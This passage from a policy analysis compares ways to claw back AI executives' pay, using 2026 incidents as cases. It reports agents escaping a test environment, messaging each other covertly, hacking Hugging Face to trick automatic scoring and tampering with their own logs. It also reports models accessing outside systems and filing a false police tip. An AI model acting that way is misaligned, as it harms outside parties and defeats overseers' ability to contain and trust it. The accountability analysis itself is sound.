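Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would develop powerful AI responsibly, refused to sign when he left. He later said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman responded to the report by writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former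 employees from their promises.

Altman's signature is good evidence of constructive knowledge, since he had every opportunity to read the clauses, but it does not prove that he had read them. A clawback that required actual knowledge might therefore not have applied to him. Under a role-based clawback, he would have had to explain why, as chief executive, he did not know what his company was threatening to do to its staff.

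The episode shows that an AI company's lawyers can write terms that reach vested equity, though no court decided whether these were enforceable. It also shows that such terms can silence people who want to warn the public. A safety clawback could have the same effect if it allowed recovery for "reputational harm", as some companies' broader policies do, because an executive who publicly revealed a dangerous flaw would damage the company's reputation. The policy should therefore say that reporting a danger never triggers recovery.

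OpenAI's threat seems to have been powerful even though the company never carried it out. Employees like Kokotajlo stood to lose most of what they owned.

### Would losing a year's pay change a founder's decisions?

Anthropic's founders are in a very different position. In 2026 the board granted each of the Amodeis about 2.9 million stock units, and 1.43 million options to buy shares at $17.66. At the offering price of $83, these awards were worth:

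Stock units: 2,911,440 × $83 ≈ $241.6 million

Options: 1,431,490 × ($83 − $17.66) ≈ $93.5 million

Losing all $335 million would be a record penalty by the standards of Wells Fargo or Purdue, but it is only about 1.7% of a founder's $19.9 billion stake. Between November 25 and December 3, Anthropic's shares rose from a low of $73.85 to a high of $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That added $11.6 billion to each founder's stake, about 35 times the 2026 awards. Courtney Yu of the pay-data firm Equilar, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026), says founders in general can live off the equity they already own.

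A made-up example shows how little the clawback might affect a decision. Suppose that releasing a system early would raise the share price by 5%, but carries a 10% chance of a serious failure. If the failure happens, the share price falls by 30% and the founder loses the whole 2026 award. For a founder who cares only about money, the sums are:

Gain from releasing early: 5% × $19.9 billion ≈ $1 billion

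Expected loss from the fall in the share price: 10% × 30% × $19.9 billion ≈ $600 million

Expected loss from the clawback: 10% × $335 million ≈ $34 million

The founder still gains by releasing early. To change that, the clawback would have to take about $4 billion, or a fifth of the stake, which is also what a founder would have left after giving away the promised 80%. Annual pay is far smaller than that, so the policy would have to cover shares that founders have held for years. Most of those shares are an ownership stake rather than pay for any recent decision, so taking them is much harder to justify on the ground that the founder never earned them.

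The same policy would affect other executives more. Rao's 2026 awards were worth about $228 million at the offering price, a fifth of the value of the 14 million options he received when he joined in 2024. Heads of research or safety who joined later may have more of their wealth in recent awards, so a clawback could be a serious threat to them.

The calculation also assumes that founders want to maximise their wealth, which is doubtful for people who say they will give most of it away. They may care more about reputation and control. As Gerut notes, the founders have arranged to keep control of Anthropic even if they donate their shares. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, and a rule suspending that vote after a serious safety failure might worry a founder more than losing a year's pay. The founders would probably have to agree to such a rule.

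## What has been proposed for AI executives in 2025 and 2026

No US law requires an AI company to recover executives' pay after a safety failure. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have introduced such a bill in Congress or a state legislature, although a clause in one of the many state AI bills could have been missed. The 2026 bills on recovering pay from failed banks' executives do not cover AI developers.

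Legislators who want AI executives to face consequences have mostly proposed prison, and most of the other measures would apply to companies.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, developers had disclosed several cases of agents hacking outside organisations.

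The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to such cases. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute.

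The new bill has separate tests for the people who run agents and the people who build them, as the news site MeriTalk describes it:

- Operators would come under the hacking law if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they "knew, or had reason to know," of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

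An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the operator test presumably concerns the operator's own recklessness. Existing law punishes someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly causes damage. The bill would apparently replace the intentional break-in with the decision to run the agent. A developer that tests its own agents might also count as an operator.

The developer test requires knowledge, but of a kind that is easy to prove. A developer needs reason to know only that an agent can hack, not that a particular safeguard is flawed. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know. If that is right, almost every leading developer already meets the knowledge requirement, and a case would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. The test would work much like a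 role-based standard with a reasonable-steps defence.

Hawley's first description of the plan was narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he proposed criminal charges for companies that knew their agents were capable of crime and failed to create reasonable safeguards. Adding "had reason to know" would prevent a company from escaping charges on the grounds that nobody had read the test results.

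A proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would make liability depend on more specific knowledge. According to Forkast, companies would face criminal and civil liability for failing to fix "known loopholes". Like Tsetis's proposal, this would spare a company that never looked for problems.

### Would the bill reach a chief executive?

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley spoke of holding corporations liable. The reported tests cover "operators" and "developers" but do not mention executives, so whether executives could be held liable depends on how the bill defines those terms and how courts connect a company's offence to the people who run it.

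The hacking law applies to individuals as well as companies, and an executive who personally ordered a reckless deployment could be charged under ordinary criminal principles. The chief executive in the opening case would be harder to prosecute. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but prosecutors who charged her personally would have to show what she knew or had reason to know. They could accuse her of helping the company commit the offence, but they would normally have to prove that she meant to help.

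Courts could instead extend the Park doctrine beyond food and drug law, but that would be a large step for an offence that requires knowledge. If Congress wants the result Murphy describes, it would be safer to specify which officers are responsible and what each must have known.

Even a conviction would not by itself make an executive lose her bonus, but it might allow her company to recover the bonus if its clawback policy had a misconduct clause.

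### Twenty years in prison for breaking a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office sets a penalty of "not more than 20 years in prison" for people who try to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means they could lose their federal charter and have to surrender their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Sanders modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

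The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks or can plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules.

An executive could therefore go to prison even if her system had harmed nobody. She could also escape this penalty after a disaster if the department had approved the system. The ban is meant to prevent a technology from existing, whereas a clawback responds to a safety failure that has already happened.

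A company may discover what a system can do only after training it, so an executive might approve a training run in the honest belief that the result would be legal, and then learn from tests that it was not. It therefore matters a great deal whether prosecutors would have to prove that she knew the system exceeded the legal limit. The words "attempts" and "circumvent" suggest deliberate conduct, and American courts usually presume a guilty-mind requirement when a penalty is this severe. The final text should still state one, because 20 years in prison for an honest mistake would far exceed anything the DeCosters or Purdue's executives faced.

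Casar was still promoting the bill on November 30, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Scripps News described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Measures aimed at companies

Other proposals would not take money from executives personally. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people harmed by AI systems bring product liability claims (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). One ground for a claim is a developer's "failure to exercise reasonable care" (quoted in Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies, but only for certain chatbot conduct towards children, such as encouraging self-harm (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD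 Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit lawsuits over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion in property. To qualify for this protection, a developer would have to show that it did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it published safety reports, so a developer that was merely careless could still qualify. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

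Two state laws already carry penalties, but they fine the developer rather than its chief executive. Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek fines, which run up to $1 million per violation, when a large developer breaks the law's transparency and reporting duties or its own published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act began with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* recounts how Governor Kathy Hochul replaced much of it with language close to California's. The final maximum was $3 million, about a sixth of what Anthropic reported paying Dario Amodei for 2025.

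| Measure | What makes someone liable | Who bears the penalty | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Knowledge, or reason to know, of hacking ability, and no reasonable safeguards | Developers; executives only if the text or the courts extend it | Announced October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Trying to break or evade a ban | People and companies | Unveiled September 2026 |
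| AI LEAD Act | Includes lack of reasonable care | Companies | Introduced 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Specified chatbot conduct towards children | Companies | Passed Senate committee April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield developers that were not intentional or reckless | Companies, if they lose the shield | Proposed, April 2026 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Breach of transparency and reporting duties | Companies | Enacted |

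Senate leaders have also discussed requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were doing so. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

Any federal bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Democrats will then take control of Congress, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so sponsors may find more support if they reintroduce their bills, though Trump could still veto the bills.

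### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review, it describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
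3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure that managers deal with the findings.

The accord contains no penalties, and no agency supervises it. It also does not specify who qualifies as independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

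The companies have since agreed to deadlines of December 31, 2026, for forming the internal team and hiring an outside auditor, and January 31, 2027, for having minimum standards for their controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker commitment about directors, that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

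### Does the accord make directors personally liable?

Scott Kupor, who joined the Trump administration from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that it does. Fox Business reported in October 2026 that Kupor believes directors who ignore the findings will be personally liable.

The accord cannot create that liability itself, because it has no legal force. But Kupor's argument has some basis in the oversight duty that Delaware law already imposes. For example, an auditor might tell a board committee that a developer's monitoring misses most attempts by its agents to leave a test environment, and the committee might note the report but never follow up. If an agent later escaped and caused serious harm, shareholders would have a dated document showing that the directors received the warning. That would make it harder for the directors to argue, as Boeing's could, that managers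 had kept the danger from them.

Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, so a committee that asked managers for a plan and accepted a poor one would probably not be liable. Shareholders would also have to obtain the report, since the accord does not require publication. The duty arises under Delaware law, so it may not apply to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Insurers paid the whole Boeing settlement, so directors held personally liable may pay nothing themselves.

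So the accord could make an existing claim easier to prove against directors who ignore a clear warning. It doesn't put executives' pay at risk, but a company could use the same reports to do so. Its pay terms could cancel part of an executive's unvested award if she failed to fix a serious audit finding by the date the board committee set. In the example above, the company could apply this clause before any agent escaped, and the executive could not claim she hadn't been warned. Managers would then want a lenient auditor, so the committee should choose the auditor itself.

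### The case for strict company liability

According to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, an unusual mix of people supported making AI companies liable for what their systems do by October 2026. They included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang; the White House adviser David Sacks; and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan also said the authorities could already charge chief executives as well as companies. Agreeing that companies are liable does not settle whether they should pay even when they have been careful, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls a core dispute.

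Since January 2026, California's law AB 316 has prevented companies from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that this is not strict liability, because a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). A New York Times editorial, republished by DT Next as *Product liability*, compares AI with toxic chemicals and nuclear power, which are already subject to strict liability. Lawmakers also applied strict liability to early aviation.

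The economic case is that strict liability affects whether a company releases a system at all, as well as how carefully it does so. Suppose a release would earn $500 million, and after every reasonable precaution there is still a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm:

Expected harm: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the company is liable only for carelessness, it owes nothing for this remaining risk and releases the system. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $500 million, so it waits until the system is safer. Strict liability also doesn't require anyone to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which is useful when the industry has no settled standards.

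### Objections to strict liability

Some people who worry about AI safety are unconvinced by strict liability. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that strict liability leaves fatal gaps when applied to highly capable systems, rests on faulty analogies and will struggle to win political support. One gap is that a company cannot pay for more harm than its assets and insurance cover. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that no payment could make up for a catastrophe, and so prefers licensing and testing in advance.

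Deciding who should pay is also hard. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task as candidates. Openly released models make the decision harder because their makers may have no control over how others use them. Kahn warns that strict liability could restrict open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to sell the finished service itself.

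RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's plan to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to escape. The comparison is fair when a criminal directs an agent to steal, but poor when an agent hacks someone without any user asking it to, because there is then no criminal user to blame instead of the AI company.

Opponents have a better argument, which is that a developer cannot charge for all the value it creates. In the example above, suppose users would gain $2 billion from the system, mostly through cheaper research and better software. The release would be worth making despite the $1 billion of expected harm. But the company would receive only $500 million of the benefit and have to pay for all the harm, so it would hold the system back. It could raise prices to cover the risk, but a Chinese competitor beyond the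 practical reach of US courts would not have to. Liability for carelessness avoids this problem, since a company that takes proper care can release the system.

This argument depends on courts being able to recognise proper care. If they cannot, companies will release some systems whose expected harm exceeds their benefits, and the victims will bear that harm. It is also an argument against making companies pay damages, and is much weaker against clawbacks. A chief executive with a 1% chance of losing $5 million has an expected loss of $50,000, which is unlikely to stop a release worth billions to users.

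ARI (2025), a policy group, describes a different approach in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, in which the government could offer immunity to companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. The Illinois bill resembles this, though companies would publish reports rather than accept audits. Immunity could encourage companies to be open about problems, but it would weaken their financial incentive to fix them. A state that granted immunity could still require clawbacks, so that the people who approved a dangerous release would risk losing pay.

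### What strict liability would do to an executive's pay

Under strict company liability, the chief executive in the opening case would lose money only through the company's results. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and pays $20 billion in damages, and its shares fall by 2% as a result:

| Person | What she holds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive without a founder's stake | $30 million of unvested shares | $600,000 |
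| Founder | $20 billion of shares | $400 million |

The first executive would also keep her $2 million bonus if it depended on past revenue. Strict liability would therefore affect founders much more than hired managers, whereas a clawback of annual pay affects hired managers much more.

A strict liability case could also leave a board with less evidence for recovering pay. To win a negligence case, victims must examine who approved the release, which warnings managers received and what they did about them. The judge in the Silicon Valley Bank case made findings on such matters. Under strict liability, victims could win without this evidence, and the company would have a reason to settle before anyone investigated. A board with a role-based clawback would then need to run its own inquiry. A legislature that adopted strict company liability could address this by requiring an independent investigator,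 with access to the company's internal records, to report on the causes of every serious failure.

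## The 2026 agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic: the three standards applied

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and visa applications to the US State Department. Both companies have published enough about these incidents to try out the three standards, but not enough to judge any real executive.

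### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of very hard exercises. It ran the models with reduced safeguards, in an environment without direct internet access. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage.

The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, reached the internet, and began looking for help in other organisations' systems.

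OpenAI later reported that between July 10 and 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. Hugging Face did not then know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on July 21.

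### Who at OpenAI had warnings

OpenAI's two August accounts show that some staff saw signs of trouble weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not public |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
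| July 5 | Incident responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system | Took the system offline, rebuilt it and fixed the known flaws |
| July 7 | Not public | Restarted the hacking tests |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. It has not identified the team that saw the activity in May, explained why the news did not reach those leaders, or said who approved the restart. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting one, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

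OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". Which one the company meant would matter a lot in a clawback dispute, because "should" comes close to admitting carelessness, while "could" may mean only that the signals look clearer in hindsight.

Outside investigators have not filled the gaps. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two groups examined only behaviour from July 7 to 13, after the warnings in May and June. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted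 independent auditing.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the same day. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he called the decision to keep testing "reckless" and set an October 1 deadline for answers to 16 questions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so calling an individual at OpenAI reckless by that test would require showing that the person knew of the danger. More documents may come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve its records (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

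Staff may also have known about a second incident. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The earliest happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

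Anthropic shared responsibility for these tests with an outside partner. It had told Claude that the environment was simulated and offline, but a misunderstanding with the partner left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An executive in charge of the tests might blame the partner. TSB's technology chief also relied on a supplier, and the regulator fined him for not checking what the supplier told him.

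Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, an outside firm, had noticed anything odd before July 23. He also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and when staff must tell the company's leaders about an incident. In September he wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered these questions.

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious cases and published them on October 9. A State Department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

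In a separate test on July 18, 2026, a model visited a website about unsolved murders and wrote that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before it reached investigators. Police said Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and reported it on October 7 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). They called the delay "unacceptable".

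Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania makes it a crime for "a person" to knowingly give police a false report. The model is not a person, and nothing public suggests that any employee knew about the tip when the model sent it. Under a rule that requires knowledge of the particular act, there may therefore be nobody to hold responsible.

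### Four executives at an invented company

Suppose a fictional AI developer has an incident with the same timeline as OpenAI's. The example needs some made-up facts about who read and decided what, so its results are not evidence about anyone at OpenAI.

- The chief executive has often warned in public that AI agents could become dangerous hackers. She approved a plan that put automated monitors on most training and coding work but not on hacking tests. The company had no rule about which warnings must reach her, and none did before July 20.
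- The head of research is in charge of testing. An employee emailed her a report about the agents' behaviour in May, but she never opened it. She approved the restart on July 7.
- The head of security is in charge of monitoring and incident response. His on-call staff recorded the June alert but did not tell him. On July 5 he learned that agents had taken control of an internal system, and he had the known flaws fixed within two days. He did not object to the restart.
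- The finance chief approved every request for safety funding and has no role in testing.

The company's clawback applies to all four executives' bonuses for the year if an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission. For the two tests that concern knowledge, the relevant danger is that agents could defeat the controls meant to contain them.

| Post | Actual knowledge | Had reason to know | Role-based, with reasonable-steps defence | Strict liability |
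|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Keeps her bonus | Keeps her bonus | Loses part | Loses it |
| Head of research | Keeps her bonus | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it |
| Head of security | Loses it | Loses it | Loses part | Loses it |
| Finance chief | Keeps her bonus | Keeps her bonus | Keeps her bonus | Loses it |

The result in the actual knowledge column is unfair. The head of security loses his bonus because he investigated the July 5 incident and saw what the agents had done, while the head of research keeps hers because she did not open her email. She would lose it for wilful blindness if she had told staff to stop sending such reports, but not for being behind on her email.

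The head of security would also have a good argument for keeping his bonus. He knew about one set of flaws and had them fixed, and the agents later escaped through a different one. If the clawback required knowledge of the particular flaw, he and everyone else would keep their bonuses. He loses his only because the clause requires just the knowledge that agents could defeat the company's controls, which he had because he had recently seen them do it.

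The role-based standard treats these two more sensibly. The head of research approved a restart without finding out how the agents had behaved in earlier tests, and a competent person in her post would have checked. The head of security should have read his own team's record of the June alert before letting the tests resume, but he acted quickly and fixed what he found, so the board takes only part of his bonus.

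The chief executive's case is the hardest. She could say that she hired qualified people and paid for monitoring, and that no chief executive can supervise every test. But at this company it was her job to decide which warnings must reach the top and who could stop a dangerous test. She also approved leaving the riskiest tests unmonitored.

OpenAI's findings suggest that the missing monitors mattered. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it has expanded its monitoring since the incident and become better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so a monitor bought in May might have missed it. This weakens the evidence against the invented chief executive.

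The finance chief loses her bonus only under strict liability. It is hard to argue that she didn't earn it, and the threat of losing it could not have made her run the tests more carefully. The best reason to take it is to give every senior leader a stake in safety. Wells Fargo's board did this when it cancelled the bonuses of eight executives it had not accused of wrongdoing.

Small changes to the facts would change the results in the table. If the finance chief had refused to pay for monitors on the hacking tests, she would probably lose pay under the role-based standard too. The chief executive would have had reason to know if the employee had sent her the May report instead.

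### General warnings and particular flaws

AI developers publish a lot about what could go wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had sent emails without permission during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had already described milder forms of the same recklessness in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's behaviour.

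In August, after discovering that some safety filters were switched off on platforms its contractors used, Anthropic concluded that there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us" (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone who read that knew the company might have more undiscovered problems, but could not have known what they were.

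A clawback rule that treated such warnings as knowledge would cover nearly every AI executive and give them a reason to publish less. But if the rule ignored the warnings, a company could describe a danger in detail and do nothing about it, and its executives could still claim that the accident surprised them.

The drafter could avoid both problems by defining knowledge in terms of past events. An executive would count as knowing of the danger if she knew that one of the company's systems had already got past a control, even if the next failure involved a different flaw. A published warning would help show what a competent executive should have looked for, but it would not prove knowledge. This definition is easier to apply to agents that break out of tests than to a danger that gives no early signs.

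### When the cause is unclear and AI does the monitoring

The explanation for the Hugging Face attack changed within weeks. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood Research later told Forlini that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, its version of the test did not include the check that the agents were trying to fool.

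OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some similar cheating, which "may have contributed" to the agents' behaviour. METR says independent researchers would need to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to establish causes properly (The Decoder). If a clawback required proof that an executive's decision caused the failure, she could dispute it for years. It is much easier to find out whether she asked about earlier incidents before approving a restart.

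Companies also increasingly rely on AI to notice trouble. Hugging Face first spotted the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through security alerts. If an automated monitor flags a dangerous act and nobody reads the alert, it is unclear whether anyone at the company knows about the act. A clawback policy could treat the person assigned to receive the alert as having reason to know. It would also need to specify what that person must do, since monitors produce false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and a board could check whether staff complied.

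The records may be unreliable. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had put a lot of work into tampering with logs of their own actions. A company that wants to use logs as evidence in a pay dispute should store copies where its agents cannot change them.

Anthropic had a different problem, because its records existed but nobody had found the incidents in them. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, far too many for an executive to read, but it did not need to read them by hand and published its first three cases a week after it began looking. That speed does not by itself show that its leaders had reason to know from April, because the search was easier once OpenAI had shown the industry what to look for. A fair test would be whether a competent developer would already have been searching its records in April 2026.

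### What should count as a trigger when the harm was small

OpenAI noticed the most harmful of these incidents within about a week, while the others went unnoticed for more than two months:

| Incident | Known harm | Time before the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Access to production servers, internal data and private code | About a week |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Unauthorised access | About three months for the earliest |
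| False police tip | None to the investigation; a spam filter caught it | 72 days |
| First 19 visa applications | None processed | About 13 months, if Anthropic found them in late September 2026 |

In the case of the visa forms, some executives' pay would have vested before malus could be applied. The options that Anthropic granted Dario Amodei for 2025, for example, had all vested by the end of that year.

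A trigger based on serious harm would probably miss every incident except the Hugging Face attack, and might miss that too. Anthropic said that the incidents it disclosed in October had minimal real-world impact, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. That seems right, but luck was part of the reason. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person.

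A breach of the company's own safety policy could instead trigger recovery. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the OpenAI models might have reached a level of risk at which the company's policy required it to pause their development. This trigger does not depend on harm. But the company writes the policy and usually decides whether it has broken it, so executives at a developer with a vague policy would be less likely to lose pay than those at a developer with a strict one.

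A better trigger might be any unauthorised action by an AI system on someone else's systems. An outsider can check whether that happened, and it covers all four incidents. The board could set the amount recovered by how serious the lapse was, judged by how many warnings staff had received, how long the company took to notice, and how quickly it told the people affected, so that a junk visa form isn't treated like a major hack. The nine days that Anthropic took to tell the police would count separately from the 72 days it took to find the tip. Federal officials have told developers that disclosing such incidents immediately is "not optional", but PJ Media notes that they did not specify a penalty.

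The biggest objection to this trigger is that it punishes companies for looking for incidents. Anthropic found most of its October cases by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report and no reason to cut bonuses. The clause should therefore reduce or waive the penalty for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly. Failing to search the records regularly should be a separate trigger.

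If the lapse itself were the trigger, the board of the invented company could act without waiting for an attack. The head of research approved the restart on July 7, days before the agents broke into anyone's servers. The board could cut her bonus for that decision even if the other company had kept the agents out.

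## How the three standards compare across the cases

| Case | Trigger | Standard | What executives lost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSK Auto (Jenkins) | False accounts after subordinates' misconduct | Strict | $2.8 million | The SEC, in a settlement |
| Wells Fargo (Stumpf and Tolstedt) | Sales scandal | Mixed | About $135 million | The board |
| Wells Fargo (eight other executives) | The same scandal | Strict in effect | About $32 million | The board |
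| Silicon Valley Bank | Bank failure | Gross negligence, in a pending suit | Nothing by August 2026 | The courts |
| TSB (Abarca) | Failed computer migration | Role-based | £81,620, as a fine | The regulator, in a settlement |
| Purdue | False marketing of OxyContin | Role-based, with no clear reasonable-steps defence | $34.5 million | Prosecutors and a judge, through a plea bargain |
| Boeing | Two crashes | Knowledge-based (bad faith) | Nothing; insurers were to pay $237.5 million | The parties, with court approval |
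| Star Entertainment | Warnings kept from the board | Role-based (reasonable care) | A$1.34 million in penalties | A court; two executives have appealed |
| Microsoft (Nadella) | Two hacks | None, because he volunteered | About $5.5 million | Nadella and the pay committee |

Executives lost the largest sums where nobody had to prove what they knew. Boeing's directors paid nothing, and shareholders could have held them liable only by proving bad faith. But the standard explains only part of the difference. Wells Fargo's executives had far more unvested stock than Abarca had income, and Purdue's executives were bargaining to stay out of prison. The CSK Auto, TSB, Purdue and Boeing cases ended in a settlement or a plea, so those amounts partly reflect what each side feared would happen if the case continued. Only Star's executives received penalties after a contested trial.

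The cases also don't reveal how the same executive would have behaved under a different standard, but a simple model can at least show what she would gain or lose under it.

### Should she order a safety test?

Suppose an AI executive is about to release a system and can order one more safety test. She cares only about her own money, and all amounts are in millions of dollars:

- The system has a serious flaw with probability 0.2.
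- The test finds half of such flaws.
- A system released with a flaw fails visibly half the time.
- If the clawback applies, she loses 10.
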